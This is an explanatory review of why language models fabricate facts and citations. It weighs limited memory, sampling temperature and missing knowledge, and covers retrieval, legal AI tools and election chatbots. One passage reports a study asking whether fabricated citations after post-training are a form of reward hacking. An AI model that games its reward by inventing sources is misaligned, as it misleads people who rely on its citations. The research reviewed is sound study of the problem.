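With ten bits of memory per fact, a model that recalls every fact must accept at least about one in 1,000 false statements as true. For a model that recalls only half the facts, that minimum falls to about one in four million, because its memory has fewer facts to cover. Adding a threshold afterwards can't recover this advantage if the model has already used its memory to store every fact.

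Guo and Li tested their theory on small networks trained from scratch to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters, and on Qwen3.5-2B fine-tuned to recognize 10,000 book numbers (ISBNs) or random 13-digit numbers. Some false strings did score as high as true ones. In the fine-tuned models, the scores separated true strings from false ones with 14 to 22 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. The small networks fit the theory less closely when training put little weight on the true strings, because the scores then spread out instead of bunching at two values. A bigger limitation is that the models only judged strings they were given, so the experiments don't test whether a model would write a false one itself.

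### How much a model can hold

Researchers measure a model's capacity by training it on random data, which can't be compressed, and counting how many bits it retains. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight) in GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, summarized in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), estimated about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter on random labels, depending on how one fits the line. Measured capacity depends on the data and the training, so no single figure applies to all language models.

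One standard test uses made-up biographies, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) puts the content of each at about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. At the middle figure of 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 42 million of these biographies, but it also has to hold grammar, programming languages and everything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

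Guo and Li argue that random facts usually get only the space left over from language and reasoning, because those improve a model's predictions more. Xu and colleagues found signs of this in small models trained on invented facts, similar to those in a family tree, and rules for combining them. When the number of facts stayed the same, models trained on more rules accepted more false facts, though the effect was smaller in larger models.

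The capacity figures also cast some doubt on the experiments with added facts. Going by Qwen3-8B's published dimensions, the small adapter had about three million trainable weights. The 8,192 digits it failed to learn come to about 27,000 bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. Guo and Li's adapters stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits per weight, roughly 20 to 30 times as much, though in a different model on a different task. So the small adapter may not have been full. Each fact appeared only about twenty times in training, and more repetition might have fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that adapter size is only a stand-in for memory. Their experiments show that models lose facts they have seen, but don't establish that lack of room is the cause.

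### The puzzle of invented references

Invented references are a good test of this explanation because even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university websites and in several indexes. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a theorem that ties fabrication to facts appearing exactly once in the training text, and noted that it doesn't cover references. There is therefore no statistical reason for a model to invent titles, yet these were among the first fabrications to become notorious. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause.

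In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that they found 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated, and that the fabricated ones often paired real authors with titles that didn't exist. The photocopier made a similar mistake when it put a real number on the wrong room.

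Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science papers and found that 19 didn't exist. Among the other 81, the model's records were more accurate for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count). Above about 1,000 citations, the records were nearly word for word. Niimi uses citations as a rough measure of how often a paper appeared in the training text, which OpenAI doesn't disclose. Because the correlation leaves out the 19 nonexistent papers, it is stronger evidence about garbled details than about outright invention.

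The pattern of errors within each record also suggests lossy recall. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports from earlier studies that models get titles right most often and do worst on DOIs, the codes that identify papers online. A model can partly predict a title from the paper's subject, but it has to store a DOI digit by digit. In one of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title, year and first author of a real paper but made up the other authors. Its training data evidently mentioned the paper, but may seldom have included the full list of names, because people usually cite a paper by its first author and "et al." A detail can be rare even when the paper is famous, so this evidence doesn't clearly distinguish lossy memory from missing knowledge.

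Some of these references get into print. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. The count of fabricated references at one conference, SIGCSE TS, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One reference had a real title and the right venue, but every author was wrong.

### The fixes that follow

If limited memory is the problem, a larger model should make fewer errors. With the same medium adapter and 8,192 added facts, Qwen3-32B got 29 percent wrong, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got 38 percent wrong. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on references is also consistent with this, although OpenAI changed much more than size between the two.

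A second option is to choose the training data more carefully, so that facts people ask about come up often and trivia doesn't take up space. Guo and Li favor more training on important facts and more weight on rejecting false statements. Some kinds of extra data may not help. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding facts that followed from the rules did not reliably make models better at telling true basic facts from false ones.

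Guo and Li, Wang et al., and Xu et al. all recommend external memory, which in practice means retrieval. Retrieval works only as well as its search for the right document. The missing-knowledge explanation supports the same fix equally well.

Kalai and Vempala mention a more telling version, a database built only from the model's own training text. Because the model has already been trained on that text, the database makes sense only to someone who thinks the model can't recall it. That satisfies the third check. The second check is harder to meet, because they credit the idea to work from 2022, before either their paper or Chiang's essay. They used the explanation to justify a fix that already existed.

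Lossy memory doesn't explain much about why a model answers at all. Wang and colleagues' learner has to answer every question, but real assistants can decline. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training. In the post-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 percent, even though the request didn't change the weights or whatever was stored in them. In the three original models without post-training, the same request lowered fabrication from 9 percent to under 1 percent, though those models rarely cited anything. On questions about real but obscure works, fabrication rose from about 5 percent before post-training to 57 percent at its last stage. It seems unlikely that the models forgot enough during post-training to explain that rise.

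## Is randomness in choosing words to blame?

Decoding software usually picks each next word at random, favoring the likelier ones. According to the random-choice explanation, this randomness causes fabrication. The right word may have been ranked as most likely, but the software happened to pick the one below it. If most fabrication happens this way, the fix is easy, because a developer can lower the temperature without retraining the model.

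### What temperature does to a false answer

The model first gives each word i a raw score zᵢ. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which T is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Sydney a score of 2, Canberra 1.5 and Melbourne 0.

| Temperature | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
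| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the model answers "Sydney" every time, so the chance of the right answer, "Canberra", falls from 36 percent to zero. If the two words swapped scores, the same change would raise the chance of the right answer from 47 percent to 100 percent. Whether temperature zero helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the most likely word is correct.

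On average, it should help a calibrated model, but only up to a point. Suppose each possible answer is right with exactly the probability pᵢ that the model gives it. At temperature one, the software picks answer i with probability pᵢ, so the chance of a correct answer is Σpᵢ². At zero, it always picks the likeliest answer, which is right with probability p_max. The gain from removing the randomness is

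p_max − Σpᵢ² ≤ p_max − p_max² ≤ 1/4

With probabilities of 57, 35 and 8 percent, always choosing the most likely answer instead of sampling raises accuracy from about 45 to 57 percent. The gain can never exceed 25 points, and it is zero for a birthday the model knows nothing about, because all 365 dates are equally likely. Lowering the temperature therefore can't help when a model knows nothing about the answer, which is when one would most expect fabrication.

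### Who recommends a low temperature

OpenAI's help page on prompt engineering recommends a temperature of 0 for most factual uses, including "truthful Q&A". It also warns that randomness is not the same as truthfulness, and it cites no test of the recommendation. On the company's developer forum, a user asked whether lower temperatures make answers more correct. One reply said that factual accuracy would probably improve, since the model would choose the most probable word at each step.

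The advice has also reached lawyers. *Model Temperature*, a guide from NetDocuments, which sells document software to law firms, says that legal users will usually want the lowest setting because consistency and logic are paramount in legal work. A law firm may want the same clause from the same prompt whatever it believes about fabrication, so a low setting is weaker evidence than it first appears that the firm blames fabrication on random word choice.

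Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, complained that guides like these rarely cite sources or evidence. OpenAI also gave no reason for its default temperatures, 0.7 for GPT-3.5 and 1.0 for GPT-4, and in its technical report on GPT-4 it described the temperatures used in testing as a "best-guess".

On several newer models, developers can't follow the advice. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that changes the temperature from its default. Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

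### Tests between zero and one

Renze and Guven gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. The models answered each question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. GPT-3.5 also showed no significant change on an exam of 1,000 questions (p = 0.40), although two of that exam's ten parts, on legal reasoning and mathematics, did show significant differences when analysed separately. Renze and Guven still recommend a temperature of zero, because it makes results reproducible without reducing accuracy.

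This was a useful correction to the guides, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't quite test fabrication, because the right answer is on the page and the model can't invent a fifth option. Most of the models also did slightly worse as the temperature rose, and 100 questions may be too few to tell a small real decline from noise.

A more recent test, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It put 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming to models released in 2025, and another model asked follow-up questions. For the first three subjects, the tested models had to cite sources, and an automated judge looked up each source to see whether it existed and supported the claim. For programming, the judge checked whether the software packages and functions in the answer were real.

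Claude Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported or invented claims was 60.0 percent at temperature zero and 59.6 percent at one. For GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the rate was 77.1 percent at zero, 77.2 at 0.6 and 77.5 at one. Between zero and one, Claude's rate fell and GLM's rose, both by less than half a point. Within individual subjects, no rate changed by more than two points. Fan and colleagues call the influence of temperature negligible. They cite a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, which tested clinical questions and also found no significant benefit from setting it to zero.

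In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), which tested GPT-4.1-nano on rewriting personal documents, the average number of detected errors fell from 2.48 at temperature zero to 1.80 at temperature one. This drop probably means little, because the spread between documents was larger than the average and hardly any of the errors were classed as fabrications. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses, doesn't include temperature among its remedies, on the grounds that less randomness can't repair missing, outdated or incorrect associations in a model's weights.

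### When more randomness does harm

Some experiments do find more fabrication at higher temperatures. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models for lists of 25 items when far fewer existed, such as the colors of the Olympic rings. With Pythia-12B, an older open model without post-training, raising the temperature reduced repetition but produced more invented items and fewer correct ones. If the correct word has a probability of 51 percent, a model always picks it at temperature zero but picks another word almost half the time at temperature one.

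With randomness at zero, the model filled the surplus places by repeating itself, which a reader spots at once. Part of this increase came from false items replacing those repetitions as randomness rose. Ivgi and colleagues saw the same pattern with nucleus sampling, in which the software draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90 percent.

In *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave models the relevant facts and asked them to continue a conversation. The error rate stayed low and fairly steady at lower temperatures, then rose suddenly at higher ones. Randomness might matter more here because when the prompt contains the right answer, the likeliest words will usually be right, and raising the temperature in the softmax shifts probability away from them. However, these errors were mostly departures from the supplied text, not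 facts that a model invented from memory.

At very high temperatures, models produce nonsense. In Renze and Guven's experiment, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped quickly above 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6, by which point its output was incoherent. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which used a model to simulate shoppers choosing diapers, reports nonsensical responses above 1.8. Such nonsense isn't fabrication, because no reader would find it plausible.

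Lamba and colleagues' survey instead lists low temperatures among the causes of hallucination, along with greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest word) and beam search (keeping several candidate texts and choosing the likeliest overall). In their example, a model writing a biography picks "doctor" for a historical figure who was a lawyer, then invents a medical career to match. Low temperatures can lock in a false word, as with Sydney. But a random draw could also have produced "doctor", and the invented career would still have followed. Whether errors pile up word by word is a question about the design of language models rather than the temperature setting. Fan and colleagues' flat results count against this claim as much as against the popular advice.

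### Decoding methods meant to reduce fabrication

In 2022, Nayeon Lee and colleagues proposed a more selective remedy called factual nucleus sampling. They had found that drawing words at random made text less accurate than always taking the likeliest word, and they suspected, without having measured it, that the harm was greater later in a sentence. There are many good ways to start a sentence about a scientist, but by the time it reaches the year of birth, only one continuation is true. Their method therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on. For the t-th word, the share is

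pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

where p is the starting share, λ is the rate at which it shrinks and ω is a minimum. With p and λ both at 0.9 and a low minimum, the software draws the first word from the top 90 percent of the probability and the tenth from the top 35 percent. The share resets at the start of each sentence. Lee and colleagues reported a better trade-off between accuracy and text quality than ordinary nucleus sampling gives.

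Factual nucleus sampling does well on the three checks. Its developers cited randomness as the cause and measured its harm before proposing the fix. Someone who blamed missing knowledge would have had no reason to build it.

DoLa, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is also a decoding method, but it uses predictions from different layers of the model. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from a layer partway through. DoLa compares this with the final prediction and favors words whose probability has grown the most, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. Suppose an earlier layer gives Sydney 50 percent and Canberra 10, and the last layer gives them 57 and 35. Sydney's probability has barely grown, while Canberra's has more than tripled, so DoLa picks Canberra. Because DoLa changes which word ranks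 first, it works even with no randomness, so its success would not show that random choice causes fabrication.

Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised LLaMA models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 12 to 17 percentage points. Results were much less encouraging in a recent re-test on harder cases, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applied a version of DoLa to factual questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered wrongly with at least 95 percent confidence. The method reduced these errors from 324 to 297, or by 8.3 percent, and kept 97.1 percent of the confident correct answers.

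That is less of an improvement than it sounds, because confident correct answers outnumbered confident wrong ones by roughly three to nine times in the five post-trained models at the center of the study. At those ratios, losing 2.9 percent of the correct answers means losing about as many answers as are removed by cutting 8.3 percent of the wrong ones, and often more. Stronger settings did worse, and in one test on a Qwen model, DoLa preserved only 1 percent of the correct answers. But Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the errors that decoding is least likely to fix, so DoLa may do better on answers the model gives with less confidence.

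### Repeatability, variety and truth

Much of the confusion about temperature comes from treating a repeatable answer as a reliable one. At zero, the Australian example gives "Sydney" every time, so a lawyer who checks the answer by running the prompt again will be wrongly reassured. (In practice, tiny rounding differences on the servers can still change an answer at zero.) Temperature zero also hides uncertainty, because a word with a probability of 57 percent appears just as regularly as one with 99 percent. Developers can often still see these probabilities. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), systems such as OpenAI's programming interface typically report the probabilities for temperature one, whatever setting was used to pick the word.

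Higher temperatures make a model's answers more varied, which can help expose a guess. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic-entropy test depends on this variety. But *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher settings generally produced more differences in meaning without consistently making errors easier to detect. Some of the added variation was unrelated to whether the answer was true.

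More varied sampling does not often produce the right answer either. Huang and colleagues resampled 1,000 confident errors from two small post-trained models, and about two thirds recurred identically at a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the false answers recurred less often, but the correct answer appeared only 12 percent of the time with one model and 11 percent with the other, so most of the new answers were also wrong.

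### How much fabrication is left at temperature zero

Language models still make many errors when they choose words without randomness, which suggests that randomness isn't the main cause. Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, for their main experiment. Five post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 22,267 factual questions and got between 52 and 62 percent wrong. Ivgi and colleagues also used greedy decoding when they asked Pythia models to list works by people who didn't exist, such as a manga artist named Haru Tanemura. Invented items made up more than 30 percent of the larger models' answers.

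The best available estimate of randomness's effect on recent assistants at ordinary settings comes from Fan and colleagues, who found a difference of less than half a percentage point in error rates of 60 percent or more. Randomness accounts for more of the errors when a weak model has to produce a long list, when the correct answer is already in the prompt, or when someone raises the temperature well above one.

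Chance can still cause individual errors when average accuracy stays flat. In the two parts of the exam where Renze and Guven found significant differences, accuracy on individual questions varied considerably with temperature, even though the overall average stayed similar. Random sampling leads the model to miss some questions it would otherwise get right and to correctly answer others it would otherwise miss. At ordinary settings, it affects which questions a model gets wrong much more than how many.

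## Is missing knowledge the cause, and does looking things up cure it?

According to the missing-knowledge explanation, most fabrication happens because the model never learned the relevant fact. The fact was absent from the training text, appeared there too rarely, or is newer than the text. Changing the temperature cannot supply a missing fact, so the obvious fix is retrieval, which gives the model documents to answer from when the question arrives. Wang and colleagues call missing knowledge a standard explanation and say that it motivates retrieval. Their error bound has a separate term for facts the model never saw.

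New facts are the clearest case of missing knowledge. If a model's training text ends in June, it can't include the result of an election held that November. Rare facts are harder to classify, because a model may have learned part of a fact that appeared in its training text only once or twice.

To compare a little knowledge with none, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions alongside their main benchmark. Some were about real but obscure works, such as paintings in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were about works that didn't exist. The models struggled more with the obscure works and were more likely to abstain on the nonexistent ones, which should have caused the most fabrication if a lack of knowledge were enough to cause it. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure works leave a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile.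 Outsiders can't check this against the training data of commercial models, but the result suggests that models are more likely to make things up when they know a little than when they know nothing. In principle, retrieval should help in both cases.

### How retrieval works, and where it fails

Suppose someone asks an assistant with retrieval what PGGB stands for, the question that three assistants got wrong in November 2025 without searching.

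Before a user asks a question, software builds an index of a collection of documents. It splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. (Simpler systems index keywords instead.) If the collection doesn't include a paper on PanGenome Graph Builder, no later step can compensate. The collection may also contain documents that are outdated or were never true, like the story about microscopic bees that Google's AI Overview presented as fact.

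When the question comes in, the software converts it into numbers too and searches for the passages that match it most closely. These aren't always relevant. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked one tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, decided by a different judge. The search had probably matched the judge's first name to the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther.

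The software then adds the best few passages to the prompt, along with the question. A passage may end just before the sentence that matters, such as a statement that a higher court has since rejected the rule. Including more passages reduces that risk but also brings in more irrelevant text. Magesh and colleagues cite research showing that passages that only look relevant make answers worse.

Next, the model writes its answer, still predicting one word after another. It uses its own weights as well as the passages, and nothing forces it to follow the passages. If a general rule appeared thousands of times in its training text, the model may repeat that rule even when the passage describes an exception. It can also misread the passage.

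Finally, the system adds citations, which can point to real documents that don't support the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that one tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, adds citations in a second pass and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as no longer good law. If so, the claims most likely to be false would appear without a source.

### From a research system to a product

The name "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG, comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook. They complained that language models cannot easily expand or revise their memory and may produce "hallucinations". Their system searched about 21 million passages from Wikipedia and combined the results according to

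p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y an answer and z a passage. The first factor is how relevant the search considers the passage, and the second is how likely the model is to give the answer after reading it. Suppose the search puts 80 percent of the weight on a good passage, from which the model answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent on a misleading passage, from which it answers correctly 10 percent of the time. Its chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. That is a big improvement for an obscure fact that the model would get right 30 percent of the time from memory. But if the model already knew the fact well enough to be right 85 percent of the time, looking it up made things worse. Current products usually put several passages into one prompt instead of averaging over them, but they face the same trade-off.

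Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update the system's answers without retraining the model, by replacing its index of Wikipedia. They asked about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018, using an index from one year or the other. Accuracy was about 70 percent when the index matched the year they asked about, and 12 percent or lower when it didn't.

This experiment does better on the third check than retrieval in general does, because replacing an old index with a newer one makes sense only if the problem is that the model lacks newer facts.

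A year later, Kurt Shuster and colleagues, also at Facebook, applied the method to chatbots. They based the finding in their title, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, partly on human judgments of the chatbots' replies. The method did not eliminate hallucination, though companies selling it sometimes overstated what it could do.

Microsoft built web search into its Bing chatbot in February 2023. In the launch demonstration, Bing summarized the clothing company Gap's quarterly report and gave an operating margin of 5.9 percent. The engineer Dmitri Brereton pointed out that this number was not in the report. The next month, Microsoft announced 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers from a company's emails and files. Missing knowledge is a convincing explanation for errors about such documents, because a public model was presumably never trained on them. Google's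 AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search feature followed in 2024.

Lawyers had a particular reason to want such a fix because a New York court sanctioned a lawyer in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Casetext, a legal technology company, said its CoCounsel assistant does not make up facts because it either answers from reliable sources or doesn't answer. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, bought Casetext for $650 million. A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Its rival LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

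These companies cited the explanation, so they pass the first check. But LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters already owned the country's two main legal databases, so they would have had good commercial reasons to build assistants on top of them whatever they believed about fabrication.

### Testing the legal tools

Magesh and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, tested these claims with 202 legal questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on place or time, such as questions about overturned cases. Thirty asked for simple facts, like who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick questions that made the tools look bad. They pasted each question into the tools by hand and graded the answers themselves. A grader who hadn't seen their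 grades agreed with them on 85 percent of a sample of 48 answers.

An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited a source that supported it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source. It counted as hallucinated if any of it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. This definition of hallucination is much broader than fabrication, since it includes misreadings of documents and true statements with the wrong citation.

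| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three when it answered the same questions without any documents, so retrieval probably helped. But the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which would tend to raise its error rate.

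Ask Practical Law AI does about as well as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it gave so few complete answers. It searches only a library of articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not the cases and statutes themselves. About 46 percent of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44 percent for Westlaw and 21 percent for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer.

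Because the tools list the documents they retrieve, Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and work out what had probably gone wrong. Poor search contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Poor search contributed to only 20 percent of Westlaw's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent. Westlaw often retrieved the right case but described it incorrectly. In one answer, it reported that a court had recognized users' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker. In another, it claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which is impossible.

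Some errors came from documents that were genuine and relevant but no longer the law. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching cars as valid and cited the case that had overturned it. Such errors contributed to 38 percent of its hallucinations, though the error categories overlap. Adding more text doesn't fix this unless the system can also identify which text has authority.

There were also true fabrications. Westlaw quoted a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The fabrication seems to have come from a 1996 court case that Westlaw had retrieved.

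### What the companies replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. In a statement that infoDOCKET reprinted, Thomson Reuters objected that the product was not meant for researching primary law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) agreed that the comparison with LexisNexis was unfair. The objection was reasonable, but Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the study came out, and the Westlaw tool then hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

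Thomson Reuters then disputed the new figure. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, saying that internal tests found accuracy of about 90 percent "based on how our customers use it". Some of the gap between 90 and 42 percent could arise because Magesh and colleagues did not count incomplete answers as accurate, but counting all of them would raise the tool's accuracy to only 67 percent. The rest would have to come from customers asking easier questions or from more generous grading. Easier questions are a plausible explanation, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and warn that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use.

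LexisNexis said nobody from the Stanford team had contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Both companies relied on internal data that outsiders can't check.

LexisNexis also said it had not promised perfection, only that linked citations would be free of hallucination. That can be true if it means each link leads to a real document. But as Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet the same standard.

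*How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) later proposed replacing the term "hallucination" with "errors", because people often define hallucination narrowly as fabrication. This is a good argument, and it fits the Westlaw tool, which misread real cases more often than it invented them. It also applies to advertising a product as nearly free of hallucinations, since a lawyer who relies on a misread case is in trouble too.

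### Seven chatbots and the midterms

Voting rules should suit retrieval well because they are short, election offices post them online, and they change too often for a model to rely on its training text. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services before the US midterms of November 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's search features. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the research from the consultancy Dewey Digital, which took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races.

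In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. McQue (2026) reported these findings on NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

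These errors are hard to blame on a simple lack of knowledge. The services averaged about ten citations per answer across the whole study, so they were evidently drawing on web pages. The correct dates were available to all of them, yet Claude's error rate was about three times ChatGPT's. The difference probably comes from how each service searches, which pages it prefers and how it uses them. States United, a nonpartisan group that works on elections, similarly complained that chatbots often rely on crowdsourced websites instead of authoritative ones. The 13.9 percent figure combines outdated answers with inaccurate ones, so the share that was fabricated is unknown.

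Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic told NPR the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The organizers of a 2024 test had similarly cautioned, in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. In this case, however, the researchers replied that they had compared the developer and web versions and found the results similar.

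Microsoft said only that it had improved how Copilot answers election questions. OpenAI responded about a separate experiment, in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, and said it didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. None of the three companies explained why a chatbot with access to the right date would give the wrong one.

Error rates in this area also depend heavily on the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections.

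The Spanish results suggest that a system with less to work with can fail to answer more often. For the same voting questions, the services gave no answer 32 percent of the time in Spanish and 14 percent in English. A refusal leaves the voter without an answer, but it is less harmful than a false deadline. Only 15 percent of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

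### Which errors go away

Looking things up comes close to a cure on short questions with one clear answer, such as those in OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. GPT-4o scored about 38 percent when OpenAI introduced the test in 2024, and a version with web search later reached 90 percent. GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1 percent. About 3 percent of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

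Results on Fan and colleagues' main benchmark, *HalluHard* (February 2026), are less encouraging because an automated judge checks long answers against the sources they cite. The numbers below are the percentages of claims that failed or, for programming, of whole answers that failed.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
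| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT's by more than a quarter. It helped little on the legal questions, most of which came from Magesh and colleagues' set, and GPT did slightly worse on them with search than without. Magesh and colleagues had argued that law is unusually hard for retrieval because the right answer may depend on several documents and on which court outranks which. The *HalluHard* results are consistent with that, although a change of two points may be chance.

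For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated references that don't exist or have the wrong details from claims that their sources don't support. With search, the rate of bad references fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Claude and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT. This is good evidence that retrieval removes most invented references.

Search reduced unsupported content less. It fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent for Claude, but only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent for GPT. So even with search, about half of GPT's claims on research questions were not in the source it cited, although the source was nearly always real. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly identified the SimpleQA paper but added that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

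An invented detail about a real paper is harder to catch than a fake title, because the reader has to read the paper instead of just searching for its title. Magesh and colleagues made the same point about legal citations. To check one, a lawyer has to read and understand the case and compare it with the claim, which uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

These rates probably overstate somewhat how often claims are false. A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, and the automated judge agreed with human readers on only 88 percent of decisions about content. But the judge applied the same standard with and without search, so the large improvement in references and the smaller one in GPT's content are probably real.

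Some of the remaining errors still come from missing knowledge. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they may have had access to a paper's title and a short summary but not the details. Better software should fix this. Fan and colleagues expect stronger search and more careful reading of sources to reduce these errors, but they are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

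Other errors occur even when the model has the full document. Westlaw's tool, for example, had the text of a case but reported the opposite of what the court had decided. More documents wouldn't have prevented that error. Comparing each claim with its source afterward might have caught it, though the program doing the comparison could also misinterpret the case.

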